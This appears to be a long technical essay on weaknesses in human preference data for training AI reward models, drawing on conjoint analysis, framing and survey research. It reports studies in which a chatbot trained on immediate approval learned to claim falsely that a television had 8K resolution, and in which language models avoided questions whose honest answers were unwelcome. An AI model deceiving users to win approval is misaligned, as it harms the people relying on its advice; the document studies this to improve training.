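Clayton and colleagues found no sign that repeat agreement depends on the options, which seems to conflict with the difference between easy and contested pairs. They measured repeat agreement for 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples, and the figures from one sample barely predicted those from the other (a correlation of 0.23, which could be chance). When they compared the samples by type of respondent instead, the correlation was 0.85. But each figure came from only 50 to 100 people, so they could have missed differences of several points. Their articles also varied only in source and headline, so few pairs were probably as one-sided as the easy kidney cases. AI comparisons range from a good response against a broken one to two responses that are almost the same, so annotators are probably much more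 consistent about some pairs than others.

### When noise changes a reward model's ranking

Whether swapped answers damage a reward model depends on how they are spread across pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, not estimate exact probabilities. If annotators swap the same share t of answers on every pair, the observed share choosing A is t + (1 − 2t) × the true share. As long as t is below one half, a true share above one half stays above one half, so most recorded answers in each pair still favor the better response.

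Unequal swap rates can change the order even when the majority in every pair stays right. Suppose 80% of annotators truly prefer the accurate response in pairs that differ only in accuracy, and 75% truly prefer the longer response in pairs that differ only in length. Factual errors are hard to spot, so annotators swap 20% of their answers on accuracy, but anyone can see which response is longer.

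| Pairs that differ in | True score difference | With 20% swapped on all pairs | With 20% swapped on accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Length | 1.10 | 0.62 | 1.10 |

Now the reward model compares a short, accurate response with a long, inaccurate one. If it was trained on true preferences, accuracy counts for more and the accurate response scores higher. The same happens if annotators swap 20% of all their answers. If the swaps affect only accuracy, the long, inaccurate response scores higher, even though most annotators still chose the accurate response when accuracy was the only difference.

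Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, studied the same issue for search engines, where labels mark documents as relevant or not. Haddad proved that for some loss functions, uniform noise never changes which of two scoring models looks better. This is not guaranteed if the noise can vary freely from one search to another.

The logarithmic penalty that reward models normally use lacks the guarantee even when noise is uniform. If annotators swap 15% of their answers, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly and always scores the better response 5 points higher has an average penalty of 0.76. A useless model that gives every response the same score has a lower penalty, 0.69, because it never makes a confident prediction that a swapped answer contradicts. This is less of a problem in practice, because training can keep the correct ranking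 and shrink the gap from 5 points to about 1.7, which lowers the penalty to 0.42. The danger is greater when something prevents training from finding the best scores, such as too simple a model or too little data.

The uneven consistency that researchers have measured so far is mostly harmless. A logit model already predicts that people will be less consistent when two options are close in value, as in the contested kidney pairs and the pairs where they had called one response only slightly better. Unevenness would be harmful if annotators were less consistent about a particular quality, such as accuracy, than its importance to them explains. None of these studies tested for that, but a developer could, by repeating some pairs that differ in accuracy and others that differ in length, chosen so that careful annotators prefer the better response equally often in both sets.

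### Response time as a clue to strength of preference

A choice doesn't show how strongly someone prefers an option, but the time they took may. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. It describes a person who gathers noisy evidence about two options. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which is the difference in value, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold b on either side. A cautious person has a high threshold. The model gives

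P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2bv)]

average response time = (b / v) × (e^(2bv) − 1) / (e^(2bv) + 1)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2bv. Choices alone reveal only the product of caution (b) and value (v), which is the scale problem again, but response times can separate the two. An annotator with b = 1 and v = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and so does one with b = 2 and v = 0.5. The second annotator is more cautious and cares half as much, and so takes four times as long on average.

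Echenique and colleagues proved that response times make it possible to recover the average preference of a varied group, even if each person is anonymous and answers only one question. Choices alone can't do this, however many there are. The proof assumes everyone has the same threshold.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They estimated how much the group cared about the amount and the delay, and compared the result with the average of the individual estimates. The group estimate from choices alone was about 6.5 degrees off in direction, and adding response times cut the error to about 3.6 degrees. The improvement is modest, and choosing between two sums of money takes little reading.

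An annotator may spend two minutes reading a pair of long responses and five seconds deciding between them, so the total time will mostly reflect how long the responses are. A quick answer could mean a strong preference or an unread response. People also get faster with practice, as the students labelling tweets did. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for time not spent deciding and for differences in how cautious people are, but they did not test their method on AI responses.

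The standard datasets of AI preferences don't record response times, although recording them would take almost no effort. A developer who starts doing so should compare an annotator's time on one pair only with that person's times on pairs of similar length, and should not simply discard fast answers. In the kidney experiment, average stability was 92% for answers that took at least nine seconds and 93% for all answers.

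## Choices without consequences

A person can give the same answer every time in a survey and still choose differently when the choice has consequences. Someone who picks a $100 laptop bag twice in a survey hasn't spent $100 either time, so we can't tell from their consistency what they would buy. The gap between choices without consequences and choices with them is called hypothetical bias.

An annotator's choices have few consequences for the annotator. Whichever response they choose, they move on to the next pair, and any advice in the response is meant for someone else. How much this matters depends on what goes wrong in surveys when respondents have nothing at stake.

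### Overstated prices and distorted trade-offs

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects published definitions of hypothetical bias. Many define it as people saying they would pay more for a product than they really would. Others include any inconsistency between what people say and what they do. It helps to separate two errors that respondents may make: exaggerating how much they want the product at all, and wrongly weighing its features against its price and one another.

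Conjoint researchers work out the most someone would pay for a bag by comparing it with buying nothing. Suppose the bag's features are worth 5.0 to a buyer, each dollar of price subtracts 0.05, and buying nothing is worth 1.0. The most this buyer would pay is the price p at which 5.0 − 0.05p = 1.0, which is $80. Adding a handle worth 0.8 would raise that maximum by 0.8 / 0.05 = $16.

Buying nothing may seem less attractive in a survey because the respondent doesn't actually keep any money. If buying nothing is worth only 0.2, the bag appears to be worth $96, but the handle is still worth $16. Or the respondent may give less attention to price, so that each dollar subtracts only 0.04, which raises both figures.

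| | Whole bag | Handle |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that count | $80 | $16 |
| Buying nothing seems less attractive | $96 | $16 |
| Price seems less important | $100 | $20 |

Only distorted trade-offs can affect a comparison between two AI responses. If annotators overvalue both responses by the same amount c, the difference between them is (V_A + c) − (V_B + c) = V_A − V_B, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same probability. So survey respondents' exaggeration of what they would spend is not, by itself, a reason to distrust AI preference data. It is more worrying if respondents give price too little weight, because annotators could do the same with the drawbacks of an AI response. Users need time to read it and may lose money by acting on bad advice, and the annotator doesn't share that loss.

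### How much people overstate

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both what people said they would pay for a product and what they paid when they had to buy it. Across 115 comparisons, the stated amounts were 21% higher on average.

They also compared asking "What is the most you would pay?" with inferring the amount from choices, as conjoint analysis does. Direct questions overstated the amount by about 20% on average, and methods that inferred it by about 26%. Academics commonly believe that direct questions exaggerate more, and one pricing textbook calls their results useless at best. After allowing for other differences between the studies, Schmidt and Bijmolt predicted the following overstatements.

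| Setting | Direct question | Inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods | 9% | 19% |
| Everyday goods, only students | −2% | 7% |
| Specialty goods | 28% | 40% |
| Everyday goods, real prices measured after practice auctions | 33% | 46% |

Schmidt and Bijmolt offer two possible explanations. People who face many choices in a row may make the first one almost arbitrarily and then stay consistent with it, so their answers look like stable preferences but don't reflect what they would pay. They may also compare the prices on the screen with one another instead of judging whether any of them is acceptable. Because the studies used different methods on different products, both the result and the explanations are less certain than an experiment would make them. The result also concerns what people would pay for the whole product. Direct questions could give a good estimate of that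 and still give a poor estimate of how much the handle matters.

The last row of the table is odd, because practice auctions come before the real bids and shouldn't affect survey answers. The practice presumably makes people bid more cautiously. If so, even the "real" price depends partly on the procedure, as the construction view predicts.

Other researchers have found far larger gaps. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons in 50 papers, reports that stated amounts were on average 3.2 times the actual ones. The review grew out of doubts about contingent valuation, a type of survey that asks people how much money they think something is worth, often something shops don't sell. A company therefore can't apply a correction factor from one kind of product to another.

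Schmidt and Bijmolt found that hypothetical bias was no smaller in studies that let people inspect or test the product before naming a price. The estimate was 1% larger, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. This suggests that people exaggerate mainly because they don't have to pay, and only secondarily, if at all, because they can't see what they would get. On the different-task view, reading both responses in full should protect annotators from this bias, but they still face no consequences for choosing badly.

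### Making survey answers count

The remedy is incentive alignment, giving respondents a reason to choose as they would with their own money. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, ran an experiment in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Some diners chose between descriptions of dinner specials in an ordinary conjoint survey. Others knew that the researchers would draw one of their choices at random and make it binding. Since any choice could be the binding one, these diners had a reason to take every choice seriously.

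The researchers then used each survey to predict choices it had not included. For the top two choices, predictions from the incentive-aligned survey were right 59% of the time, compared with 26% for the ordinary one. In a second study, with snacks, the figures were 36% and 16%. Diners whose choices counted were also more sensitive to price, and their tastes varied from person to person in a different pattern. So the ordinary survey had distorted the trade-offs as well as any overall enthusiasm for dinner.

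A restaurant can cook any dish on its menu, but a company testing ideas for a laptop bag may have only one finished bag. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, solved this problem with a lottery that economists already used to measure what people will pay. It works in four steps.

1. The respondent answers an ordinary set of conjoint questions.
2. The researcher uses the answers to calculate the most this person would pay for the one real bag.
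3. A computer draws a price at random.
4. If the price is no higher than the calculated amount, the respondent must buy the bag at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale.

The answers determine whether the respondent buys but don't affect the price. Suppose the bag is worth $80 to someone, and the computer draws a price between $50 and $120. If they answer truthfully, they buy at $70 and gain $10, and they don't buy at $90. If they exaggerate so that the calculation gives $96, they only add purchases at prices between $80 and $96, which is more than the bag is worth to them. If they play down their interest, they miss bargains. And if they don't know which version of the bag exists, they can't work out which answers would be safe to distort. Ding proved that each respondent does best by answering truthfully when everyone else does. In a test with packages built around the iPod music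 player, the mechanism predicted purchases substantially better than a standard survey.

However, a small exaggeration costs the respondent little. In the example, the price falls between $80 and $96 about 23% of the time, and the respondent then loses $8 on average, so exaggerating by $16 costs about $1.80 on average. Doubling the exaggeration quadruples the cost, to about $7.30. If the answer is binding for only one respondent in 40, the expected cost of the smaller exaggeration drops below five cents. Any benefit from stakes this low probably comes less from careful calculation than from people taking the questions more seriously.

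*Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025) combined 134 results from 34 articles with 12,980 participants. Incentive alignment raised the share of choices that surveys predicted correctly by 12% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 56%. This gain is useful but far smaller than in the restaurant and snack studies, where accuracy more than doubled. It was larger for durable goods and services than for goods that people use up quickly, and it grew with the chance that an answer would count. Procedures that use an inferred price, like Ding's lottery, worked as well as those that hand over a chosen product. Schramm notes that companies rarely use incentive alignment, partly because they are unsure that it works.

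### Checks against what people later did

Most of these experiments compare a survey with a choice made soon afterwards. But in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, Wlömert and Eggers (2016) surveyed 2,679 music consumers before a new streaming service entered the market, then asked the same people five months after the launch whether they had signed up.

The study compared four versions of a choice survey: an ordinary one, one that used incentive alignment, one that asked after each choice whether the person would really buy the option, and one that did both. Incentive alignment and the extra question each improved predictions of who would sign up. Combining them did not improve those predictions further, but it gave the most realistic estimates of what people would pay. A change in method can therefore improve estimates of how much people will pay without improving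 predictions of who will buy, which is another reason to keep the two faults separate.

Political scientists have tested survey choices against real decisions that involve no payment. Some Swiss municipalities used to send residents short descriptions of people applying for citizenship and let them vote on each application. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues compared these votes with a survey in which people judged invented applicants described in the same way. The applicants' attributes had similar effects in the survey and in the real votes. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a later survey of Swiss opinion on aid for adapting to climate change, justifies its conjoint design by citing evidence that the method closely replicates the outcomes of popular votes.

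The Swiss votes resemble annotation more closely than restaurant choices do. A voter spends nothing and the applicant lives with the decision, much as an annotator picks the advice that a user gets. Knowing that the decision was real did not greatly change how voters weighed the attributes. This is good evidence for the different-task view, and it fits an argument in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* that people's stated intentions should match their behaviour better when they face little personal risk.

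But voters and survey respondents had the same kind of short description, and neither group knew how an applicant would turn out as a neighbour. The comparison therefore shows that stakes alone need not change the trade-offs people make. It can't show what happens when people living with a decision learn something that those who made it did not know.

### What a consequence would be for an annotator

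A company can give a survey answer consequences by selling the respondent a bag based on it. It is less obvious what an AI developer could offer, because an annotator has already read both responses and, unlike a shopper choosing between two bags, doesn't give up one by picking the other. When OpenAI asks ChatGPT users which of two answers they prefer, they keep what they learned from both, whichever they click. So even when users compare answers to their own questions, their choice has almost no consequences.

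The developer could give the choice a consequence by letting it determine what the person gets next, such as the style of their next twenty answers. Someone who picks the page-long answer about cycling bags because it looks thorough would then have twenty more long answers to read. This is close to what the restaurant did, and it would be easy for the developer because the model can produce either style on request. However, it would only make users take account of drawbacks they notice as they read, such as length or a tiresome tone.

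People who ask their own question also have information that an annotator lacks. Someone who wants a bag for cycling to work knows how far they ride, how often it rains and what they can afford. An annotator comparing two answers to their question has to guess, and may prefer an answer that covers every possibility. Paying the annotator more would not supply the missing information.

Living with the advice means buying the recommended bag and using it. How much this reveals beyond reading the response depends on the request. Users mostly just read a poem, so an annotator who has read it knows nearly everything they will know. A user can run code within seconds and see whether it works, and so can an annotator if the developer provides the tools. But a user who buys the bag may not find out for months that it leaks.

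Developers can also pay annotators to agree with one another or with answers the developer has already settled. Such payments are not incentive-aligned, because they reward annotators for predicting the expected answer rather than reporting their own preference. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the short answer and 40% the long one, and each earns a bonus for matching another annotator chosen at random. Someone who prefers the long answer but knows about this split will choose the short one, because it wins the bonus 60% of the time instead of 40%. If everyone reasons this way, they will all choose the short answer, and the data will not show the minority's preference. Ding's lottery avoids this problem because a respondent's reward depends on how much they value the bag, not on anyone else's answer.

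Paying annotators a bonus for matching the developer's answers makes sense when they are supposed to apply the developer's judgement, or when one response contains an error the developer has already found. The bonus gives them a reason to read the guidelines and check facts, but also to hide any preference the developer does not share.

AI models now make some of the comparisons, and researchers have begun to attach consequences to their choices too. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and required each model to carry out the one it chose. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was repetitive, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The experiments do not show whether having to do the task changed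 the choices, because they did not include matching choices with no task to carry out. It is also unclear whether a long task burdens a model in a way comparable to how paying for dinner burdens a diner.

### Judging advice after the outcome

When annotators judge advice, they are partly predicting how well it will work, and the advice itself influences their prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated shopping assistant. In each scenario, a shopper needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant could see a table of the products' features, so the shopper had to ask about them.

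The researchers scored the result for the shopper from −1 to 1. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that one does, and the shopper is 90% sure the claim is true. The shopper expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and expects 0. Someone who judges the two conversations as soon as they end will therefore prefer the lie, while someone who waits until the television has arrived will compare −1 with 0 and prefer the truth.

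Waiting for real outcomes is slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues used simulated ones. After each simulated purchase, a language model predicted the likely outcome, and the judge saw this prediction before giving feedback. Even if the simulation wrongly reports 8K resolution one time in five, the lie scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than the truth. The chatbot can't raise that score by sounding more confident, as long as the simulation doesn't use what the chatbot said.

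Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a Llama 3 model, one on immediate feedback and one on feedback given after simulated outcomes. They then recruited 200 people. Each person asked one of the two chatbots about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

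| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Result for the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. The difference was 0.05, well within the margin of error of about 0.3. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a shopper's first rating had no detectable relationship to how well the purchase turned out. Collecting more of these ratings would not have shown the developer which chatbot was better for shoppers.

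The size of the effect depends a lot on the study's design, so the 64% is not an estimate of how often people regret following a chatbot's advice in everyday life. Participants relied on the chatbot for facts they had no other way to check, whereas someone buying a real television can look up its resolution. They were also shopping for requirements the researchers had given them, without spending their own money. The training feedback came from a larger language model in place of people, so the study doesn't show that human annotators would have taught the chatbot to mislead as much.

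That last limitation also helps identify the cause. Participants had no more money at stake in their second rating than in their first, but buyers knew more by then, so new information caused the drop from 3.74 to 2.65. The remedy from market research would not have prevented it. A shopper who spent real money because of a false claim would have been just as pleased at the end of the conversation. Developers who collect approval from real users right after an answer face the same problem as developers who pay annotators.

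The remedy therefore depends on the kind of request. If a response makes a factual claim, the developer can check it and show annotators the result before they choose. If it contains code, annotators can see what happens when it runs. Simulated outcomes could help with advice about purchases, restaurants or courses, the three settings that Liang and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when an answer's effects unfold over many stages, as they would with career advice.

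### Annotators and the people they stand in for

A developer could measure how well annotators represent users by having both judge the same responses. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) provides a suitable design. People recruited online chatted with an AI system and then rated the conversation, including how much they liked it and how similar the system's style was to their own. Three outsiders answered the same questions about the same conversation and were told to judge it as if they were the user. The researchers chose this design because they thought it unclear whether outsiders' ratings of style reflect what users prefer.

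Such a comparison needs a realistic benchmark, because users don't always agree with themselves. The ChatGPT users who judged the same pairs twice gave the same answer 68% of the time. If we ignore ties, this means they picked the response they liked less about 20% of the time. An annotator with exactly the same preferences and the same rate of mistakes would also agree with the user only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A majority vote of three such annotators would agree with the user about 74% of the time, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than a single annotator. A developer who finds 68% agreement between single annotators and users therefore has no sign that the two groups want different things. Agreement of 55% would be a reason to look for what the annotators are missing.

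Comparing annotators' choices with users' behaviour is harder, because the two groups do different things. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study of the gap between AI preferences and real user engagement, 100 university students who regularly used question-and-answer platforms compared AI answers with genuine answers from one such platform and chose which they would prefer to "like or endorse". People on the platform itself are not paid to read, usually do not see two answers side by side, and may click "like" because they know the author or want to be seen to agree. If students and platform users favour different answers, the payment, the layout or the social setting could be responsible.

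It would therefore be better to start by asking users and annotators the same question about the same pairs, then ask the users again a week later, once they have acted on the advice. If annotators disagree with users both times, they probably lack something the users knew when they asked for advice. The developer could then have users note what they need the answer for and show this to annotators. If annotators agree with users at first but not a week later, both groups were judging how good the advice looked, and replacing annotators with users would change nothing.

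## How the options are described and laid out

In a survey about laptop bags, people choose between descriptions written by a researcher. The researcher decides whether to call a fabric "90% recycled" or "10% new plastic", how many prices to include, and which bag goes on the left. These decisions often change people's choices even though the bags stay the same, and market researchers have measured some of the differences. People who already knew what each feature was worth to them would choose the same way regardless. AI developers make similar decisions about the screen their annotators see, but they don't write descriptions of the options, because annotators read the model's responses directly.

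### Lean beef and fatty beef

Levin and Gaeth found in *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988) that people rate ground beef more favourably when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Researchers call this attribute framing and have offered several explanations. One is that "lean" has pleasant associations and "fat" has unpleasant ones. Another is that people take the wording as a hint, since a seller who mentions fat presumably thinks it is worth worrying about. A third is that people may read the labels as "at least 75% lean" and "at least 25% fat", which could describe different meat. In the last two cases, customers are drawing a sensible inference from how people talk.

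*A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) combined 51 papers and found a modest average effect of 0.26 standard deviations for attribute framing. A typical person who sees the favourable wording therefore gives a higher rating than about 60% of those who see the unfavourable one. The effect was larger when people evaluated several options (0.37) than when they evaluated one (0.19). But all the attribute-framing experiments asked people to judge items rather than choose between them.

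Wording that changes how people rate an option may not change what they choose. In *The effect of attribute framing on consumers' attitudes and intentions toward food*, Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues (2021) combined the results of 25 articles and found that favourable wording improved people's attitudes to a food but had close to zero effect on their intentions. They also looked for studies of what people actually bought or ate and found none.

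Framing can still change a forced choice. In *You've Been Framed* (Quaife and Chiandet, 2025), 752 women each made eight choices between two contraceptives that differed in effectiveness, how often a woman had to take them, and whether they contained hormones. Some women read that 95% of users "will not become pregnant in 1 year", and others that 5% "will become pregnant". The negative wording raised the weight women gave to effectiveness by 18%. By the study's estimates, women who read the positive wording would give up about 3.9 percentage points of effectiveness for a method without hormones, compared with about 3.2 for women who read the negative wording. But when the women ranked the three attributes directly, the two groups' rankings did not differ detectably.

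The same survey sometimes gave effectiveness over three years instead of one, so 95% became 86% (0.95 cubed). Effectiveness then counted for 10% less. This may not be a mistake. The two figures are mathematically equivalent, but the three-year figure includes later years, which people have reason to care less about. Discounting at 3.5% a year, the rate Britain's health advisory body recommends, would produce nearly the same reduction.

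Direct experience weakens framing. When Levin and Gaeth let people taste the beef, the gap between ratings under the two labels shrank. They explain this with an averaging model, in which people combine the impression from the label with other impressions, and taste counts heavily. Suppose "lean" suggests a score of 8, "fat" suggests 4, and the meat tastes like a 6. Before tasting, the scores are four points apart. If taste counts three times as much as the label, the scores become 6.5 and 5.5, one point apart.

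### How many prices to show

Market researchers often summarise a survey by the importance of each attribute, which is the difference in points between its best and worst levels as a share of the total for all attributes. In the laptop bag survey, price accounted for 54 of 205 points, or 26%. If the prices had run from $70 to $160 and every dollar had kept its value, price would have accounted for 162 of 313 points, or 52%. That increase is reasonable because a $90 difference matters more than a $30 difference, but it means an importance figure is useless without the range behind it.

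Adding levels within an attribute's existing range, such as prices between $70 and $100, increases the attribute's measured importance even though it shouldn't. This is called the number-of-levels effect. Sawtooth Software cites a refrigerator study by the marketing researcher Dick Wittink in which the measured importance of energy cost more than doubled when it went from two levels to four, although the highest and lowest costs stayed the same.

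*Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes* (Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Nutter, 1982) considered three explanations for why attributes with more levels come out as more important. Managers may define more levels for attributes they already know are critical, people may pay more attention to attributes with more levels, or the effect may come from the arithmetic of ranking. An experiment can rule out the managers' influence by randomly assigning people to versions with different numbers of levels. Researchers did this with MBA students who ranked imaginary summer jobs.

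Suppose a respondent cares most about the handle and uses price only to break ties. With two prices there are four bags, which the respondent ranks in this order: handle at $70 (4 points), handle at $100 (3), no handle at $70 (2), no handle at $100 (1). Bags with a handle average 3.5 points and bags without one 1.5, a difference of 2. The $70 bags average 3 and the $100 bags 2, a difference of 1, so price gets a third of the importance. Adding a price of $85 makes six bags to rank. The difference for the handle rises to 3 and the difference between the $70 and $100 bags rises to 2, so price now gets two fifths of the importance, even though the respondent's preferences haven't changed.

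The effect must have a psychological cause as well as an arithmetic one. If arithmetic were the only cause, the effect should weaken when people rate products instead of ranking them, because someone who hardly cares about price can give the $70 and $100 bags almost the same rating. In *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels* (1990), Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein found the effect equally strong with ratings.

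One possible explanation is attention. De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008), in *Attentional Contrast During Sequential Judgments*, trace part of the effect to contrasts between products that people judge one after another. If levels appear at random, an attribute with two levels changes from one product to the next half the time, and an attribute with four levels changes three quarters of the time, so the four-level attribute presumably attracts more attention. Another possible explanation is that people spread their answers evenly over the levels they see. An experiment that varied both the range and the number of levels supported this second explanation. In that experiment, adding two intermediate levels, which ought to be irrelevant, changed an attribute's importance about as much as tripling its range, which ought to matter a great deal.

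The simplest remedy is to give every attribute the same number of levels, as the laptop bag survey did. No attribute then gains importance from having more levels than the others, though the researcher still doesn't know how important price would be among the dozens of prices in a shop. Researchers can also check the result by measuring importance in a second way, because in the experiment on range and levels, the number of levels affected only two of the measures, while the range affected all of them. A conference paper in 2000 suggested that the effect of adding levels fades after three or four, and Orme and Hewitt (2023) ran new surveys to test that claim in *Does the NOL Effect Fade after 4 Levels of a Quantitative Attribute?*

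### First, last, left and right

A respondent who reads a list of ten attributes from the top may decide before reaching the bottom, giving the first attributes too much weight. Survey designers can shuffle the order between respondents so that no attribute benefits overall from its position.

The order of questions also affects the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. Perhaps people who had already called a tweet offensive felt less need to condemn it again.

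When annotators compare two responses, the obvious order effect is a preference for one side of the screen. Suppose annotators favor the response on the left by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a developer always shows the new model's response there. If the two models are equally good, the new one will win 55% of comparisons, and the developer will think the new model is better.

Shuffling the sides solves most of this. The short answer about cycling bags had a true advantage of 1.2. On the left, its advantage is 1.4 and it wins 80% of the time; on the right, its advantage is 1.0 and it wins 73%. The average is 76.7%, close to the 76.9% it would win without any lean. With a much stronger lean of 1.0, it wins 90% on the left and 55% on the right, and the average of 72.5% understates its advantage. The developer can still recover the true advantage by recording which side the answer was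 on and averaging the two differences in value (2.2 and 0.2) instead of the two percentages.

### When each response describes itself

In the contraceptive survey, both options in a pair used the same positive or negative wording. The wording changed how much effectiveness counted, but it didn't favour either option. Two AI responses can word the same fact differently. One may describe a bag that "stayed dry in nine tests out of ten" and the other a bag that "leaked in one test out of ten". An annotator who prefers the first response is choosing between two descriptions of the same fact, and the reward model learns to score the more positive one higher. Swapping the positions of the responses doesn't help, because the wording moves with the response.

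Framing is therefore likely to distort choices more in AI comparisons than in a well-run survey. The beef experiment suggests that the distortion will be smallest when annotators have evidence besides the response's wording, as people who tasted the beef did. Annotators can get such evidence by running the code in a response or looking up the recommended bag. Reading the whole response isn't enough, because the annotator still knows the bag only from the model's description.

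The range effect also carries over. Two responses from the same model may be about equally accurate but differ widely in length. Many choices will then depend on length, even among annotators who care far more about accuracy. Accuracy will look unimportant, just as price would in a survey that offered only $99 and $100. A developer can widen the range by including responses from weaker and stronger models, but annotators will then be judging some text that the current model would not write.

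The number-of-levels effect is harder to predict for text, which has no list of levels. Annotators may sort accuracy into right and wrong but notice many degrees of length. If finer gradations attract attention, length could gain weight at the expense of accuracy. Guidelines that discuss style under four headings and accuracy under one could have a similar effect. Both suggestions are guesses, but a developer could easily test the second by giving half the annotators guidelines with a single heading for style.

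In AI preference data, the counterpart to attribute order is the order of sentences in a response. A response with a mistake in its last paragraph will probably do better with a hurried reader than one that opens with the mistake. A survey designer can shuffle ten attributes without making the description worse, but shuffling the paragraphs of an explanation would make it harder to follow.

### Length, formatting and tone

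Longer responses got higher scores on average in PRISM, but this does not show whether people liked the length itself. A long answer usually contains more information, which is a real benefit, and takes more time to read, which is a real drawback. It also looks as if more work went into it, and only this effect is an illusion. Formatting and tone also have both real and illusory effects. Headings help readers find one fact in a page of text, and a confident tone is a useful clue if the writer is confident only when right.

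A developer can separate these features by treating them as attributes. Take one answer about cycling bags and write sixteen versions that combine four differences: correct or with one factual error, short or long, plain or with headings and bullet points, cautious or confident. Annotators then compare pairs of versions, and the developer estimates a part-worth for each difference. Suppose the results are 1.0 for correctness, 0.6 for length, 0.5 for confidence and 0.3 for formatting. Correctness matters most. Yet a wrong answer that is long, confident and well formatted scores 1.4, against 1.0 for a correct answer that is short, cautious and plain, and it wins 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever several small cues point the same way.)

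Writing the sixteen versions is the difficult part. Doubling the length of an answer means adding something, even if only an example or a repetition, so the developer has to decide what counts as the same content. Formatting is easier to vary, because software can add or remove bullet points without changing the sentences.

Subtracting a fixed amount per hundred words from every score would be cheaper, but it can penalize useful detail. Suppose each extra hundred words raises a response's score by 0.3, of which 0.2 reflects useful detail and 0.1 the appearance of effort. Subtracting all 0.3 would remove the 0.2 earned by detail, and a model trained on the adjusted scores would leave out things readers want. A developer needs to know how the 0.3 divides before correcting for it, and comparisons alone can't show that. The developer could have people use the responses, for example to choose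 a bag that meets a list of requirements, and check whether the longer versions help. The split matters more once a developer trains a model on the scores, because the model can always write more to raise its score.

### What "helpful" means

Annotators can each answer consistently and still disagree about what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, a term from psychological testing. A developer might train different models for annotators who want different things, but should rewrite the question if they only interpret the word differently.

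To test how much wording matters, Ghafouri and colleagues asked fifteen people to rate the harmfulness of two pairs of requests on a scale from 1 to 100. The two requests in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair.

Fifteen people and two pairs are too few for a general estimate, and the results are hard to reconcile. Only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more, so a 17.7-point difference between the averages is possible but unlikely. Even if everyone else shifted by almost 15 points in the same direction, those two would have had to change their ratings by at least 35 points on average, and by more if the others shifted less.

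The survey question also came in two wordings, so some people said how much they "like" an answer and others how much they "prefer" it. This variation is closer to the decision a developer faces, but the published results cover only the pairs about harm.

The larger PluriHarms dataset gives a better idea of where wording matters. More than a fifth of people rated the equivalent requests about nuclear reactors over 30 points apart, and the same was true of those about software security, but only 5% did so for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. This pattern fits the construction view's prediction that wording matters most where people have no settled opinion. But nearly everyone rated the Goldman Sachs questions as harmless, so those ratings had less room to differ.

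### Training people to choose as the model assumes

If presentation affects choices, a developer could use it deliberately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with a computer game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50. People learned the rules, watched two short drives that began in the same place, and chose between them.

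People can judge such a drive by the points it collected (its partial return) or by how far its moves fell short of the best ones available (its regret). Suppose two drives each start six moves from the goal and last three moves. Drive A picks up a coin and ends five moves from the goal. Drive B picks up nothing and ends three moves away.

| | Points collected | Best possible final total | Regret |
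|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | −2 | 43 | 1 |
| Drive B | −3 | 44 | 0 |

Someone who judges drives by points collected prefers drive A, and someone who judges them by regret prefers drive B. An algorithm that assumes the wrong criterion will misinterpret the choice. The logit formula gives drive A a 73% chance of being chosen based on points collected and a 27% chance based on regret.

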